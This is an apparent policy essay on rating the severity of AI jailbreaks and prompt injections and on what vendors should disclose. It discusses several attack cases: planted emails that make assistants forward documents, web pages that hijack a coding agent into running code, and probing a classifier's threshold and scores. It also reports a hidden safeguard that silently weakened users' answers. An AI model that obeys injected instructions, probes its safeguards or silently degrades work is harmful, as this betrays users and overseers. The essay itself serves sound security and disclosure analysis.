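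- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill it takes to get from the technique to a working attack. The skill in question is skill with language models, since hacking skill comes under capability gain.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. A public technique gets full marks. One that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter is keeping secret, scores 0.

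The scorer adds up the four scores and converts the total to a level. Adding the scores makes sense if each point multiplies the danger by the same factor. For example, if each point triples the danger, a jailbreak with four points is 81 times as dangerous as one with none, whether it scored 4 for capability gain and 0 on the other axes or 1 on every axis.

A jailbreak that adds nothing to what attackers can already do causes no extra harm, however many people use it. Under Anthropic's first rule, scoring stops if the capability gain is 0, and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

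The second rule is that reviewers may raise the calculated level but never lower it. They might raise it because the jailbreak produced one very dangerous output, because no fix is likely soon, or because the jailbreak is worse in combination with other unfixed findings. The rule doesn't stop a vendor from scoring the axes low to begin with. Also, if the first rule has stopped the scoring, reviewers may never consider whether a jailbreak with no capability gain of its own could be a useful step in a longer attack.

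The discoverability axis has a similar problem. Anthropic gives the highest score to a technique so easy to find that it might as well be public, and 0 to one that a trusted reporter keeps secret. An easy-to-find technique that one honest person has reported privately fits both. The higher score is safer, since the next person to find it may not be honest.

### Log4Shell in 2021 and today

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a critical flaw in a widely used free logging component. The flaw became public in December 2021. In each of the example's three versions, someone jailbreaks a model and gets it to find the flaw. Two versions are set in December 2021, when no other tool or model can find it, and the third is set today, when every scanner can.

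In 2021 the capability gain is large, because nobody else knows about the flaw and it gives the attacker a way into very many systems. The breadth score could still be 0 if the technique works only on this flaw. The other two scores depend on how hard the technique is to find and use, so the total might be modest. Reviewers could then raise the level, because Anthropic lists a new critical flaw in widely used software as an example of an output that justifies doing so.

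Today the capability gain is 0, so scoring stops and the same output is rated CJS-0, even if the jailbreak is a single sentence that anybody can copy from a forum. The rule against lowering scores applies only within one assessment. A later assessment starts again with the tools available at that time, so a CJS level means little without a date.

Despite the score of 0, an attacker who finds a server unpatched against Log4Shell can still do great damage, but a free scanner would have helped as much as the jailbroken model did. CJS is therefore more useful for deciding which jailbreak to fix first than for informing the public about how dangerous a model is.

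### Who sets the baseline

Every capability score depends on its baseline, the set of tools the scorer counts as existing, and that set keeps growing. In February, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, noted in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that an advanced capability today may become "commonplace defensive practice". Its earlier *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) described the choice of baseline as an open question.

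The hardest part of rating a jailbreak is deciding how to treat other companies' models. In July, the research group FAR.AI published attack costs for four models in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. Its testers spent $58 developing an attack that got harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every domain they tried, and $24 on one for cybersecurity alone. They found no universal jailbreak of Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that one would probably cost an attacker more than $14,000.

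If a jailbroken Grok counts as an existing tool, anything it can do for $24 is part of the baseline for Fable. The vendor with the weakest safeguards would then make jailbreaks of every other vendor's models look less severe. If the baseline includes only what rival models do with their safeguards intact, scores stay higher but don't account for an option that attackers have. Anthropic's draft refers to "comparable publicly deployed resources", which could mean either. Counting jailbroken rivals is more realistic, as long as the vendor states which rival it used and how much it cost to break.

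Techniques that work on many models at once are also hard to rate. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes an older scale, used to sort reports to 0DIN's bug bounty, on which a jailbreak is more severe the more models it affects. On Anthropic's scale, if one technique worked on ten similar models, each vendor could point to the other nine and claim that its own jailbreak added nothing to what attackers could already do. All ten might record CJS-0 for something no attacker could do a week earlier. To prevent this, scorers should exclude from the baseline anything the same technique unlocked on other models.

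A baseline that moves with every release can also hide gradual change. Suppose each of six successive models helps attackers 10% more than the last, and each is jailbroken in turn. Each jailbreak looks minor when compared with what the previous model offered, but together they make attackers 77% more effective. A vendor could show the cumulative change by scoring each jailbreak twice, once against today's tools and once against the tools available on a fixed date.

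### The CNAS scale on the same case

CNAS published *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* on June 26, 2026, while Fable 5 was still offline. It recommends that the US government rate jailbreak severity on four axes, which overlap with Anthropic's.

| What the axis measures | Anthropic's CJS | CNAS |
|---|---|---|
| Danger of what the jailbreak unlocks | Capability gain; 0 ends the scoring | Unlocks; lowest for minor or already available capabilities |
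| Range of requests it works on | Breadth, within cyberattacks | Universality, within one domain or across several |
| Length of task it survives | No separate axis | Depth, from one answer to long agentic work |
| Skill needed to use it | Ease of weaponisation | Partly covered by diffusion |
| Who can get it | Discoverability | Diffusion |

The scales would rate Amazon's finding differently. If Anthropic's tests were right, the capability gain was 0, so the finding is CJS-0 and the other axes don't matter. On the CNAS scale, "unlocks" would be low for the same reason, but an official would still rate the rest. Diffusion would be high, because the technique amounts to asking the model to fix some code and the press has described it. Universality might be moderate if the request works on many different programs. The official might then want a fix even though the finding poses little danger,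 because almost anyone could reproduce it and someone might use it on a harder target.

CNAS doesn't say how to combine the axes, or what rating would justify each response. The responses it lists range from patching the jailbreak to cutting off public access, so officials could have used the scale in June and still issued the same order. Its proposed process is more useful. CAISI and the National Security Agency would receive each report, reproduce the attack and variants of it, and test them on models from across the industry. In the Amazon case, those tests could have included the harder targets that nobody is known to have tried.

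The depth axis also captures how far a jailbreak works beyond single answers, which CJS mostly misses. When the UK AI Security Institute tested Fable 5, it needed about two more days to extend its jailbreak from single answers to parts of longer tasks. That is a big step for someone planning an attack. It would raise the depth rating directly on the CNAS scale, but it would affect the score on Anthropic's only if it made an attack easier to carry out or extended it to more tasks.

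Better attack methods can also raise scores. In February the UK institute developed an automated way to refine jailbreaks using only the model's responses, and CNAS thinks this method has made jailbreaks easier to find. A technique that deserved 0 for discoverability because it took months of specialist work might deserve a higher score once a program can find it in a day. CNAS wants government agencies and model providers to meet monthly to track whether attackers or defenders are ahead.

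### Vendors grading their own jailbreaks

Anthropic's scale would have settled the June dispute in Anthropic's favour because other models could do the same, which is the reason Anthropic gave at the time. The rule is still sensible, since the case for fixing a jailbreak depends on the harm it adds. But Anthropic helped write the scale, chose the comparison models, ran the tests and stood to gain from a low score, so other people need to see the comparison before they accept the score of 0.

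A vendor can also decide that a finding isn't a jailbreak. In June, after a researcher publicly claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, Anthropic told SecurityWeek that the post didn't show a jailbreak. It said the researcher had coaxed the model past its conversational refusals but hadn't defeated the separate classifiers that guard against the worst misuse. That distinction is reasonable, but it would be easier to trust if someone outside the company had drawn it.

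Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* warns that a scale will lack credibility if the companies it applies to own it. It suggests moving the work to a body such as OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance and is developing AIVSS, a wider scoring system for AI flaws. A founding member of AIVSS wrote the article, so it is partly a pitch. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft also have representatives among the founding members, but so do government agencies and a bank, which gives the vendors less control.

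Some findings may never get a score. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* says its writers have had to contact people at AI companies personally to get jailbreaks to the right team. It also points out that Anthropic's channel for cyber jailbreaks is open while its programme for biological and similar weapons is locked down, and attributes the difference to outside pressure after the suspension rather than to the severity of the risks.

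Anthropic has started to use the scale's terms in public, as in its September claim about "critical severity" jailbreaks of Fable 5.1. In November the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own rating system. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, reports that the system grades jailbreaks on capability gains, scope and ease of deployment, which closely resembles Anthropic's approach. A shared scale would remove the need to translate between rival ones, but the Forum's members are AI developers, so someone else would still have to check the scores.

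The government is an obvious candidate, but it was a party to the June dispute and hasn't been open about its own methods. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that the White House finalised a voluntary framework in August for testing models' hacking abilities. Two weeks later, Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) noted in *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* that the White House was not releasing its framework for evaluating frontier AI. If officials rate jailbreaks against an unpublished baseline, the public will be no better able to judge their severity than it was in June.

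It would be a modest improvement if the vendor and the finder each published a score, with a sentence explaining the rating on each axis. If the scores differed, readers could at least see what the two disagreed about.

### Whether experts would agree

Anthropic's draft doesn't report any test of whether different people give the same jailbreak the same score. With few resources, Anthropic could have ten experts score the same 30 jailbreaks without conferring, then measure their agreement with a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large differences more than small ones. Experience with CVSS, where manual scores are partly subjective, suggests that agreement would be far from perfect.

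Disagreement about capability gain would distort ratings the most. A one-point difference on discoverability changes the total by one point, but if one expert gives capability gain a 0 and another gives it a 1, the first stops at CJS-0 while the second adds up the other axes. For a jailbreak that is broad, easy to use and already public, their ratings could end up several levels apart. Moussouris and the officials also disagreed about capability gain. Scorers could reduce the problem by naming the tool they think matches the jailbreak, so that someone else can try it.

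### Prompt injection on a jailbreak scale

Anthropic designed CJS for cyber jailbreaks, and it works badly for prompt injection. Suppose a planted email gets an assistant to forward its user's tax documents. Forwarding an email takes no expertise, and any mail program can do it. Under a literal reading of CJS, the capability gain is therefore 0 and the attack is rated CJS-0, even though the attacker now has the documents.

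A scorer could stretch "capability gain" to include access to the victim's account, but the score would then depend on the assistant's permissions. Resilient Cyber raises the same problem for jailbreaks. Jailbreaking a customer service chatbot is very different from jailbreaking an agent that controls a company's live systems, even if the technique is identical, and Anthropic's four axes don't capture this difference.

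Two of the axes, how easily an attacker can find a technique and how easily they can use it, apply to prompt injection with little change. Breadth could become the share of users whose settings leave them exposed. The scorer would need to replace capability gain with ratings of what the hijacked assistant can read and do, whether the user would notice, and whether they could undo the damage. The same attack might be rated low for someone whose assistant has to ask before sending mail and critical for someone who has turned that confirmation off. The vendor should publish the score for its default settings, because most people will never change them.

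## Which published details would help an attacker

Vendors often say they can't publish a detail because it would help attackers. Sometimes they're right, since anyone can copy a working attack. But an average success rate over 129 scenarios teaches nobody how to hijack anything. The case for keeping a particular detail secret rests on four premises:

- Attackers lack the information and can't easily get it.
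- Publication would supply it in a form they can use.
- They could use it before a defence exists.
- Defenders would gain less from it than attackers.

If any of these is false, the vendor has no good security reason to withhold the detail.

### What attackers can find out for themselves

*What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001) compares a secret defence to a pit covered with leaves. The first trespasser may fall in, but survivors tell their friends, and later trespassers walk around it. Secrecy therefore works best against people who attack once, learn little from failing and don't talk to each other. It is less useful for packaged software, because anyone can get a copy, attack it safely at home as often as they like, and post the results online.

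Attackers can practise on consumer AI assistants, as they can on packaged software. Someone who wants to hijack strangers' assistants by email can subscribe to the same assistant, connect their own mailbox and rehearse the attack. In its June card for Fable 5, Anthropic argues that real attackers don't know the target's set-up and that repeated attempts make detection more likely. That is a good argument for a company's private agent, but a weaker one for a consumer product with the same default settings for everyone.

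Automation makes attacks even easier to rehearse. *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* models a game between software vendors, users and a hacker, and finds that disclosing flaws can be the best policy only when the hacker can easily search for unknown flaws. AI is making that search easier, which favours disclosure. However, vendors in the model disclose a flaw by releasing an update, so the result assumes that a fix exists.

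Attackers can't discover everything by trying. Swire contrasts the pit with a hidden camera, which can record many intruders without any of them noticing. A later version of his argument, described in Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004), includes a variable, L, for how much an attacker learns from each attack. When L is low, as in surveillance, secrecy helps the defender a great deal. A vendor's private log of suspicious accounts is like the camera, while a classifier that visibly blocks a request is more like the pit.

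### A lock without a key

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knew everything about it except the key. Modern encryption follows this principle. Swire notes that experts trusted the RSA system partly because its inventors had published the algorithm and it had withstood years of attack. By the same reasoning, a vendor's safeguard is weak if it would fail once people knew its general design.

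In the adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues, one hidden check failed less often when the attacker knew nothing about it, but it still failed most of the time.

Kerckhoffs's principle fits AI classifiers less well than ciphers because a classifier has no key. A cipher's user can quickly replace a leaked key and keep the same algorithm. If a classifier leaks, attackers can test millions of wordings on their own computers, unseen by the vendor, and the vendor may have to train a replacement. Swire also made an exception for weak algorithms. He wrote that if mathematicians learned to break RSA, hiding and deception would matter more because no fundamentally strong method would remain. Prompt injection already has no fundamentally strong defence. The principle therefore supports publishing what a safeguard inspects, but not the safeguard itself.

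### Earlier attacks and earlier fixes

Publishing a software flaw helps attackers at first. Mitra and Ransbotham (2015), in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, compared flaws disclosed in full with flaws disclosed in a limited way. Full disclosure made attacks start sooner and reach more targets, but the total number of attacks was about the same. Writing about the study in LSE Business Review, Mitra and Ransbotham describe the data as 2.4 billion security alerts from 960 firms and add that attacks on fully disclosed flaws also ended sooner. They infer that defenders put countermeasures in place faster.

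Vendors also release patches faster after disclosure. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) found in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* that disclosure made vendors nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. If a vendor had a steady 1% chance of releasing a patch each day, raising that chance to 2.5% would cut the average wait from 100 days to 40.

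These findings assume that someone can build a countermeasure. When a vendor can only make a prompt injection less likely to work, publishing the details could make attacks start sooner without bringing forward their end. But AI vendors have an advantage over software companies because they can change a hosted assistant for everyone at once. A short delay in publishing is therefore more useful when a fix is close, since the vendor can protect all its users first. A long delay with no fix in sight mostly keeps users from knowing about the problem.

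### Who can act on the information

Whether attackers or defenders gain more depends on which defenders can act on the information. Swire's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004) sorts information by how much its disclosure would help each side. Openness is best when disclosure would help defenders a lot and attackers little, and military-style secrecy is best when the reverse is true. If disclosure would help both a lot, the defenders should share the information among themselves, as the FBI and the CIA might. If it would help neither much, the information may as well be public.

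Swire finds that defenders gain most from disclosure when there are many outside users, when disclosure can't be limited to the friendly ones, and when no central authority can impose a defence. Consumer AI meets the first two conditions, but meets the third only for some defences. Only the vendor can retrain a classifier, so telling users its settings would do very little for defence. But users decide whether to connect a mailbox, and app developers decide whether to add a filter, so both need to know how often attacks succeed.

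Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, found that workarounds available to users can justify earlier disclosure, but that people who use them can leave everyone else worse off. For example, if well-informed users disconnect their mailboxes, attackers may concentrate on people who never heard the warning. Vendors can reduce this risk by showing the warning in the product or changing the default setting.

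A vendor may also have commercial reasons for secrecy. Swire's follow-up, *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, treats the security and competitive motives separately. A vendor that withholds something should say which motive applies. When Anthropic asked Claude Mythos Preview to review a draft of the June card's alignment section, its instructions allowed omissions for either reason. The model's published review says that competitive sensitivity limited the detail in a few places, but doesn't identify them.

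### Sorting eight details

The table applies the premises to details that vendors commonly publish or withhold. "Gated" means vetted evaluators or authorities get the detail but the public doesn't.

| Detail | Do attackers lack it? | Could they use it? | Before a defence exists? | Do defenders gain less? | When to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rates by surface | Partly | Only to choose a target | Yes | No | Now |
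| Number of attempts and type of attacker | Yes | No | No | No | Now |
| Which safeguards were on | Partly | Only to choose a target | Yes | No | Now |
| Results that got worse | Yes | Only to choose a target | Yes | No | Now |
| Design of safeguards, in outline | Partly | A little | Yes | No | Now |
| Flaws not yet fixed | Sometimes | Yes | Yes | Yes, until a fix | After a fix |
| Classifier thresholds | Mostly | Yes, with the scores | Yes | Yes | Gated |
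| Working attack text | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Gated |

Attack success rates by surface help people decide where to use an agent, and they don't give an attacker a method. The number of attempts is even safer to publish, because knowing that testers tried 200 times doesn't help an attacker make another attempt. Readers also need this number to interpret the success rate.

Disclosing which safeguards were on could point attackers towards people who don't have them, such as users of apps built on the API. But the developers of those apps can add defences, and will only if they know they need to.

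Vendors should publish results that have worsened because users may otherwise assume that a newer model is safer. OpenAI's connectors score fell from 0.998 for GPT-5.4-thinking to 0.963 for GPT-5.5, which means the failure rate rose about eighteenfold, from 0.2% to 3.7%. VentureBeat notes that OpenAI published the lower score without presenting it as a regression.

An outline of a safeguard should cover what the safeguard inspects, when it acts and what happens next. Anthropic's June card does this for Fable's cyber classifiers, and adds that the training data gave more weight to long agentic tasks. An attacker might infer that short questions received less attention. They would probably have tried short questions first anyway, but an outline shouldn't give much more detail than this.

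The vendor should keep an attack method private until a fix has survived tests against variations of the attack. If the usual disclosure deadline passes first, it should at least publish what the attack achieves and how users can protect themselves. Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprints of Trust*, propose giving each fixed AI safety hazard a public identifier modelled on the CVE system, so that readers can look up what went wrong.

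Access to working attack text should stay restricted even after one vendor has blocked it, because it may still work on other vendors' assistants. Researchers can publish a lot without it. For example, *ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) withholds the attack prompts from a small jailbreak study but releases the code, conversation logs and scores. However, the paper also lists a model trained to write such attacks among its releases. Withholding the old prompts achieves much less if anyone can use that model to produce new ones.

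### Pointing attackers at the weakest product

Attackers could use a very high published attack success rate to choose which product to target, but they also care how many people use it. Suppose an attack hijacks the browser agents of 1% of one product's 100 million users and 20% of another's two million. An attacker who could reach everyone would hijack a million users' agents in the first product and 400,000 in the second.

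Between products of similar size, the published rate might affect the choice. But the attacker could also try the same text on both for the price of two subscriptions, or consult an outside ranking. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, for example, includes a leaderboard of how well attacks work on leading models. (PromptArmor is a security company, so it has an interest in publicising weak models.)

In June, Anthropic published a bad result before it had deployed the fix. With the safeguards then in its products, browser attacks on Mythos 5 succeeded in 6.5% of attempts, compared with 2.0% for Mythos Preview and 0.5% for Opus 4.8. Updated safeguards, which Anthropic planned to deploy, cut the rate for Mythos 5 to zero. Fable 5, which uses the same model as Mythos 5, went on general release the day Anthropic published the result.

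I think Anthropic was right to publish. The card didn't identify the 25 scenarios in which attacks had worked, so it showed attackers which model to target but not how to attack it. A careful user could have chosen Opus 4.8 for browsing until the new safeguards arrived, since attacks on it succeeded about a thirteenth as often. If the fix had been a day away, delaying publication by a day would also have been reasonable.

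### Lists that help people probe the edges

An attacker can use Anthropic's list of what its cyber classifiers should block to try to disguise a blocked request as a similar one that is allowed. But security workers need the same list to know whether Fable will help with their work, and researchers need it to tell a jailbreak from a permitted answer. Anthropic can publish the categories with clear examples of each, and restrict access to the borderline examples it uses to train and test the classifiers.

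Keeping a classifier's blocking threshold secret protects less than it seems to. Suppose the classifier scores requests from 0 to 1 and blocks those above the threshold. An attacker who could adjust a request's score at will could find the threshold to within a thousandth in ten tries, by halving the range each time. In practice nobody has that much control, because a request can change in countless ways.

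The classifier's scores are more useful to an attacker than its thresholds. If the product displayed a score after every block, an automated attacker could tell which rewordings had helped, even while the classifier kept blocking them. Vendors should therefore restrict access to both scores and thresholds, but the public needs to know what share of harmful requests the classifier catches and what share of harmless ones it blocks.

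### The safeguard that users couldn't see

Fable 5 launched with a safeguard that did not notify users when it took effect. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original system card, in which Anthropic said it would "limit Claude's effectiveness for requests targeting frontier LLM development", such as building the infrastructure to train large models. Fortune (2026) reported that a user could receive a deliberately weakened answer without knowing it, and that a backlash began within hours of release.

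Anthropic had disclosed that the safeguard existed, though only in a paragraph of a 319-page document. It hid from users whether the safeguard had acted on their request.

Two days after the launch, Anthropic reversed the policy and apologised. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces its explanation. Anthropic said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. It said a hidden one could target requests more narrowly, which let it release the model quickly with very few false positives.

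This is Swire's camera argument, and it is sound as a point about security, because an attacker who can't tell that a safeguard has acted learns little from the attempt. But unlike a camera, this safeguard changed what the customer received. A programmer it wrongly flagged might use the weakened code, and a researcher might publish a test of Fable without knowing that the safeguard had affected the results. Outsiders also couldn't check how often it made mistakes, because they couldn't see when it acted.

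The revised safeguard sends flagged requests to Opus 4.8 and notifies the user. API customers get a reason for the refusal. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to stop blocking these requests altogether. Once users could see the refusals, they could openly dispute what Claude should refuse, as Willison did.

Vendors should always disclose that a safeguard exists, and should tell the user whenever it blocks, weakens or redirects an answer. They don't need to disclose individual monitoring log entries, because these don't change the answer. But they should disclose that they monitor conversations and who may read them, since secret surveillance threatens privacy even when it improves security.

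### When the vendor won't fix it

The rule of waiting for a fix doesn't work if the vendor thinks there is nothing to fix. Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* that a researcher asked Anthropic's coding agent to summarise a web page and tricked it into running an attacker's code up to 80% of the time. Anthropic said the agent was behaving as designed.

If a vendor takes that position, it can't also ask the researcher to wait for a fix. The researcher should be free to publish what the attack achieves, how often it works and which settings prevent it, but should keep the exact text private if it would work on other vendors' agents. The vendor should add the behaviour to its help pages, because users who don't know about the design can't allow for it.

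### The penalty for candour

A vendor may fear bad headlines even when a detail is safe to publish. The coverage of Anthropic's 31.5% browser figure, which was measured without safeguards, partly justifies that fear. VentureBeat explained the figure carefully and reported that the rate fell to 0.5% with safeguards on. It called the figure "the one solid piece of ground" in a comparison of four vendors and criticised the others for publishing less. A repost, The Alert Desk's *Anthropic's AI Hijacked 31% of the Time*, mentioned "alarming security flaws" and rated the story's urgency at seven out of ten. Its headline omitted the browser and the safeguards, though the summary below it said "before safeguards kick in".

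The Decoder ran a similar headline earlier, reporting that Claude Opus 4.5 resisted prompt injection better than its rivals but still fell to strong attacks "alarmingly often", although success rates against competing models went as high as 92%. A vendor that claims "increased resistance" without a number gives headline writers much less material.

These are only a few headlines, and one comes from an obscure aggregator. Specialist coverage has also rewarded candour, with VentureBeat crediting Anthropic with setting "a new baseline" by publishing rates for Opus 4.6, some of them very poor. None of these articles shows that Anthropic lost customers. Anthropic still published a 29.7% rate for Mythos 5 twelve days after the 31.5% figure, although it left browsers out of that card's summary.

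In theory, a vendor should look worse for publishing nothing than for publishing a bad number. Suppose five vendors have attack success rates of 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 40%. If none of them publishes, a sensible buyer assumes the average, 15.2%, for each. The three vendors below that average gain by publishing. Once they do, the buyer assumes an average of 30% for the other two, so the 20% vendor publishes as well, and everyone can guess that the last vendor is silent because its rate is higher.

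The theory works only if buyers notice when a vendor publishes nothing, know that the vendor has a result, and can compare the published numbers. If most readers treat silence as a sign that nothing is wrong, even the 1% vendor does better by saying nothing. If vendors can choose their own tests, the 40% vendor can find one on which it scores 2%.

### Would common rules remove the penalty?

Common reporting rules would fix much of this. If every vendor had to report results for the same surfaces, with the same number of attempts and equally strong attackers, no vendor would look bad merely because it alone published a number. The rules should require vendors to list the rate under default settings first, since most users have those settings, with the rate without safeguards beside it. A careless journalist would then be more likely to quote 0.5% than 31.5%.

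Sidhpurwala and colleagues argue that the lack of a standard structure for system cards will confuse people comparing products. They want a consistent format that software can read. But a format alone wouldn't be enough, because two vendors could fill in the same field with results from tests that used very different attackers.

Some evidence suggests that legal pressure changes how vendors behave. *Patch Release Behaviors of Software Vendors in Response to Vulnerabilities* (Temizkan, Kumar and colleagues, 2012) found that software vendors released patches faster under legal pressure. This finding may not apply to reporting rules, because a vendor can satisfy such a rule while training its model on the required test.

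The rules also wouldn't protect a vendor that tested its product more rigorously than required. In September, Anthropic adopted a much stronger automated attacker, which usually succeeded against an unprotected Opus 5 where the old one had rarely done so. If the rules had specified the old attacker, Anthropic would have looked far worse than its rivals for volunteering the new result. Regularly updating the required attacker would reduce this problem, as would having an outside laboratory run the strongest available test on every vendor's product on the same day. Common rules would remove most of the penalty for publishing when others don't, but vendors that test more rigorously than others would still face some penalty.

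### A model disclosure for an imaginary browser

Heron is an imaginary AI browser, and every number and date in its disclosure is invented. Its vendor publishes the rates, the regression and an outline of the safeguards, but withholds the details that would help an attacker.

> How well Heron 3 resists hidden instructions
>
> Outside testers attacked Heron 3.0 from March 2 to March 20, using the default settings for new users. They adapted their attacks to Heron's behavior and made 20 attempts in each of 200 scenarios. They tested Heron 2 the same way.

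| Invented results | Web pages | Connected email | Forms and purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts, default settings | 0.8% (16 of 2,000) | 2.5% (30 of 1,200) | 0.5% (4 of 800) |
| Scenarios with at least one success, default settings | 6 of 100 | 9 of 60 | 2 of 40 |
| Successful attempts, safeguards off | 9.0% | 7.0% | 3.0% |
| Successful attempts, Heron 2, default settings | 1.2% | 1.0% | 0.6% |

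> Attacks through email succeed two and a half times as often as they did in Heron 2. Until we fix this, we recommend disconnecting your email account from Heron. We have turned the connection off for new users. One safeguard checks incoming text for hidden instructions, and another checks Heron's actions before it takes them. Together they stopped 1.4% of harmless tasks. Heron tells you whenever a safeguard blocks or changes something. We also log suspected attacks without telling you each time, and our security staff may read the pages involved. Heron asks before it sends a message, buys anything or deletes a file. Software enforces this for purchases. For messages and deletions we rely on the model, which failed to ask in 6 of 1,000 tests with hostile web pages. We know of two unfixed flaws. One lets a web page insert false statements into a summary, and the other lets an email make Heron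 forward messages. We will publish the technical details after the fixes have held up against new variations, and will update this page by June 1 even if they haven't. We are withholding the text of successful attacks and our filter settings for security reasons, but outside evaluators have both. We are also withholding the name of the company that supplies one of the filters, for commercial reasons.

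## Disclosure to evaluators and regulators

Heron's vendor withheld its attack texts and filter settings from the public but gave both to outside evaluators. That access helps users only if the evaluators can find problems and report them. Readers who can't see the details need to know what the evaluators saw, who paid them, and whether they could have published a bad result.

### Five ways to check a private claim

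| Method | What the evaluator sees | Who usually pays | Who controls publication | What a reader may conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-back test set | The model's responses to secret attacks | The vendor or sponsors | The test's owner, and the vendor for its own card | How well the model resisted those attacks on that date |
| Paid red-teaming | Whatever the contract allows | The vendor | The vendor | What those testers achieved with that time and access |
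| Government institute | Often an unreleased model, sometimes with safeguards reduced | Taxpayers | The institute, within its agreement with the vendor | That specialists looked at certain risks, not that they approved the product |
| Independent audit | Test logs, settings and records | The vendor | The vendor, unless a law or contract says otherwise | That the vendor ran the tests it described |
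| Public competition | Entrants see the agent's responses, and the organiser sees every attempt | Sponsors, often vendors | The organiser | How often that crowd succeeded |

A held-back test set is a collection of attacks that a third party gathers, keeps secret and runs against each vendor's model. Secrecy stops vendors from training on the exact attacks, and replacing the attacks regularly keeps the test current. Dziemian and colleagues released the software for Gray Swan's benchmark without most of the attack texts, so outsiders can see how it scores an attack. They offer to run the full set on request. The 95 attacks they published had worked against the Chinese model Qwen but not against any closed model.

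A reader still has to trust that nobody changed the test set after seeing the results. The third party could prove that nobody did by publishing a hash of the test set before testing, which is a short string computed from the file that would change if the file were altered. It would publish the attacks a few years later, once they no longer worked, and anyone could check that they matched the hash.

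A firm hired to red-team a product can learn more than a benchmark shows. OpenAI's testers, for instance, knew which safeguard had blocked them. But the vendor usually decides what to publish and when. Trail of Bits' findings on Comet came out seven months after Comet reached its first users.

Selective publication can mislead even when every testing firm is honest. Suppose attacks would succeed in 5% of all scenarios, and a vendor hires five firms that each test a different random 100. Each firm has about a 12% chance of finding two or fewer successes, but there is about a 47% chance that at least one of the five will. The vendor could then truthfully report that an independent firm measured a rate of 2% or less. The vendor would prevent this by naming the firms before they start and reporting on all of them afterwards.

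An auditor checks the vendor's records to see whether the vendor ran the tests it describes, on the version it sells, and reported all the results. An audit might have caught the error in Anthropic's July card, where thinking was left on in tests labelled "without thinking". But a weak test is still weak evidence, even if the records are accurate. A vendor that chooses its own auditor can also look for a lenient one, as Anderson found with security evaluations.

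A public competition brings in attackers the vendor didn't choose. In Dziemian and colleagues' contest, a small number of skilled people disproportionately influenced the results, so a low success rate may partly mean that few experts took part. Successes also kept rising in proportion to attempts, which suggests participants hadn't run out of ideas when the contest ended.

Gray Swan had held its contest six times by August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model developed by Reflection. Gray Swan has also organised a three-week bounty for prompt injections against "production agent harnesses", the software in which customers run these agents. This software is closer to what consumers use than a model in a simulated inbox. Reflection is a sponsor of the bounty and one of its targets.

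### Gray Swan's ties to the vendors it scores

Anthropic and OpenAI both rely on Gray Swan for their main outside evidence on prompt injection, so its independence matters. Its competition paper has 31 authors, 17 of whom worked for Meta, OpenAI or Anthropic, which all had models in the contest. Another five worked for the British and American government institutes. The UK institute and AI developers sponsored the contest. Zico Kolter, a senior author and a co-founder of Gray Swan, joined OpenAI's board in 2024.

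None of this shows that anyone manipulated the results. Claude Opus 4.5 beat OpenAI's models despite Kolter's seat on OpenAI's board, and participants couldn't see which model they were attacking. Gray Swan also built the stronger version of Shade that made Anthropic's models look much worse in September.

Vendors could have more influence over the choice of scenarios. The paper names OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta among those that helped design them, but not Google, whose Gemini 2.5 Pro had the worst result. A vendor that knows what kinds of task are coming can prepare for them without seeing a single attack. (The Beam report lists Google DeepMind as a partner in the contest, so any such advantage may have gone.)

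Vendors also choose which external results to publish. The paper gives results for xAI's Grok 4 and Amazon's Nova, but Anthropic and OpenAI leave both companies out of their accounts of later editions. Gray Swan could solve this by publishing each edition's results for every tested model on a date fixed in advance.

### What the UK institute promises

The UK AI Security Institute tests models at the vendors' invitation. It set out its terms under its old name, the AI Safety Institute (2024). It keeps the details of its methods confidential so that nobody can manipulate the tests, and aims to publish "a select portion" of its results, leaving out proprietary, sensitive or security-related information. It isn't a regulator, takes no responsibility for a vendor's decision to release a model, and doesn't aim to declare any system safe.

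The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* explains that the science of evaluation is too new for an outside evaluation to certify a system. A vendor that writes "tested by the UK AI Security Institute" in a launch post is therefore reporting only that a test took place, and readers still need the result.

Some of what the institute publishes is about what a model could do for an attacker rather than how hard it is to get past the safeguards. In April, for example, it reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed a simulated 32-step attack on a network in three of ten attempts. The institute's interim findings on Fable 5's safeguards, which were less flattering to Anthropic, appeared in Anthropic's own card.

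Time is another limit. The institute estimates that a light, automated evaluation takes one to two weeks, including checks and reporting, and that its most thorough tests take several weeks. The institute's testers were still working on their jailbreak when Fable 5 launched.

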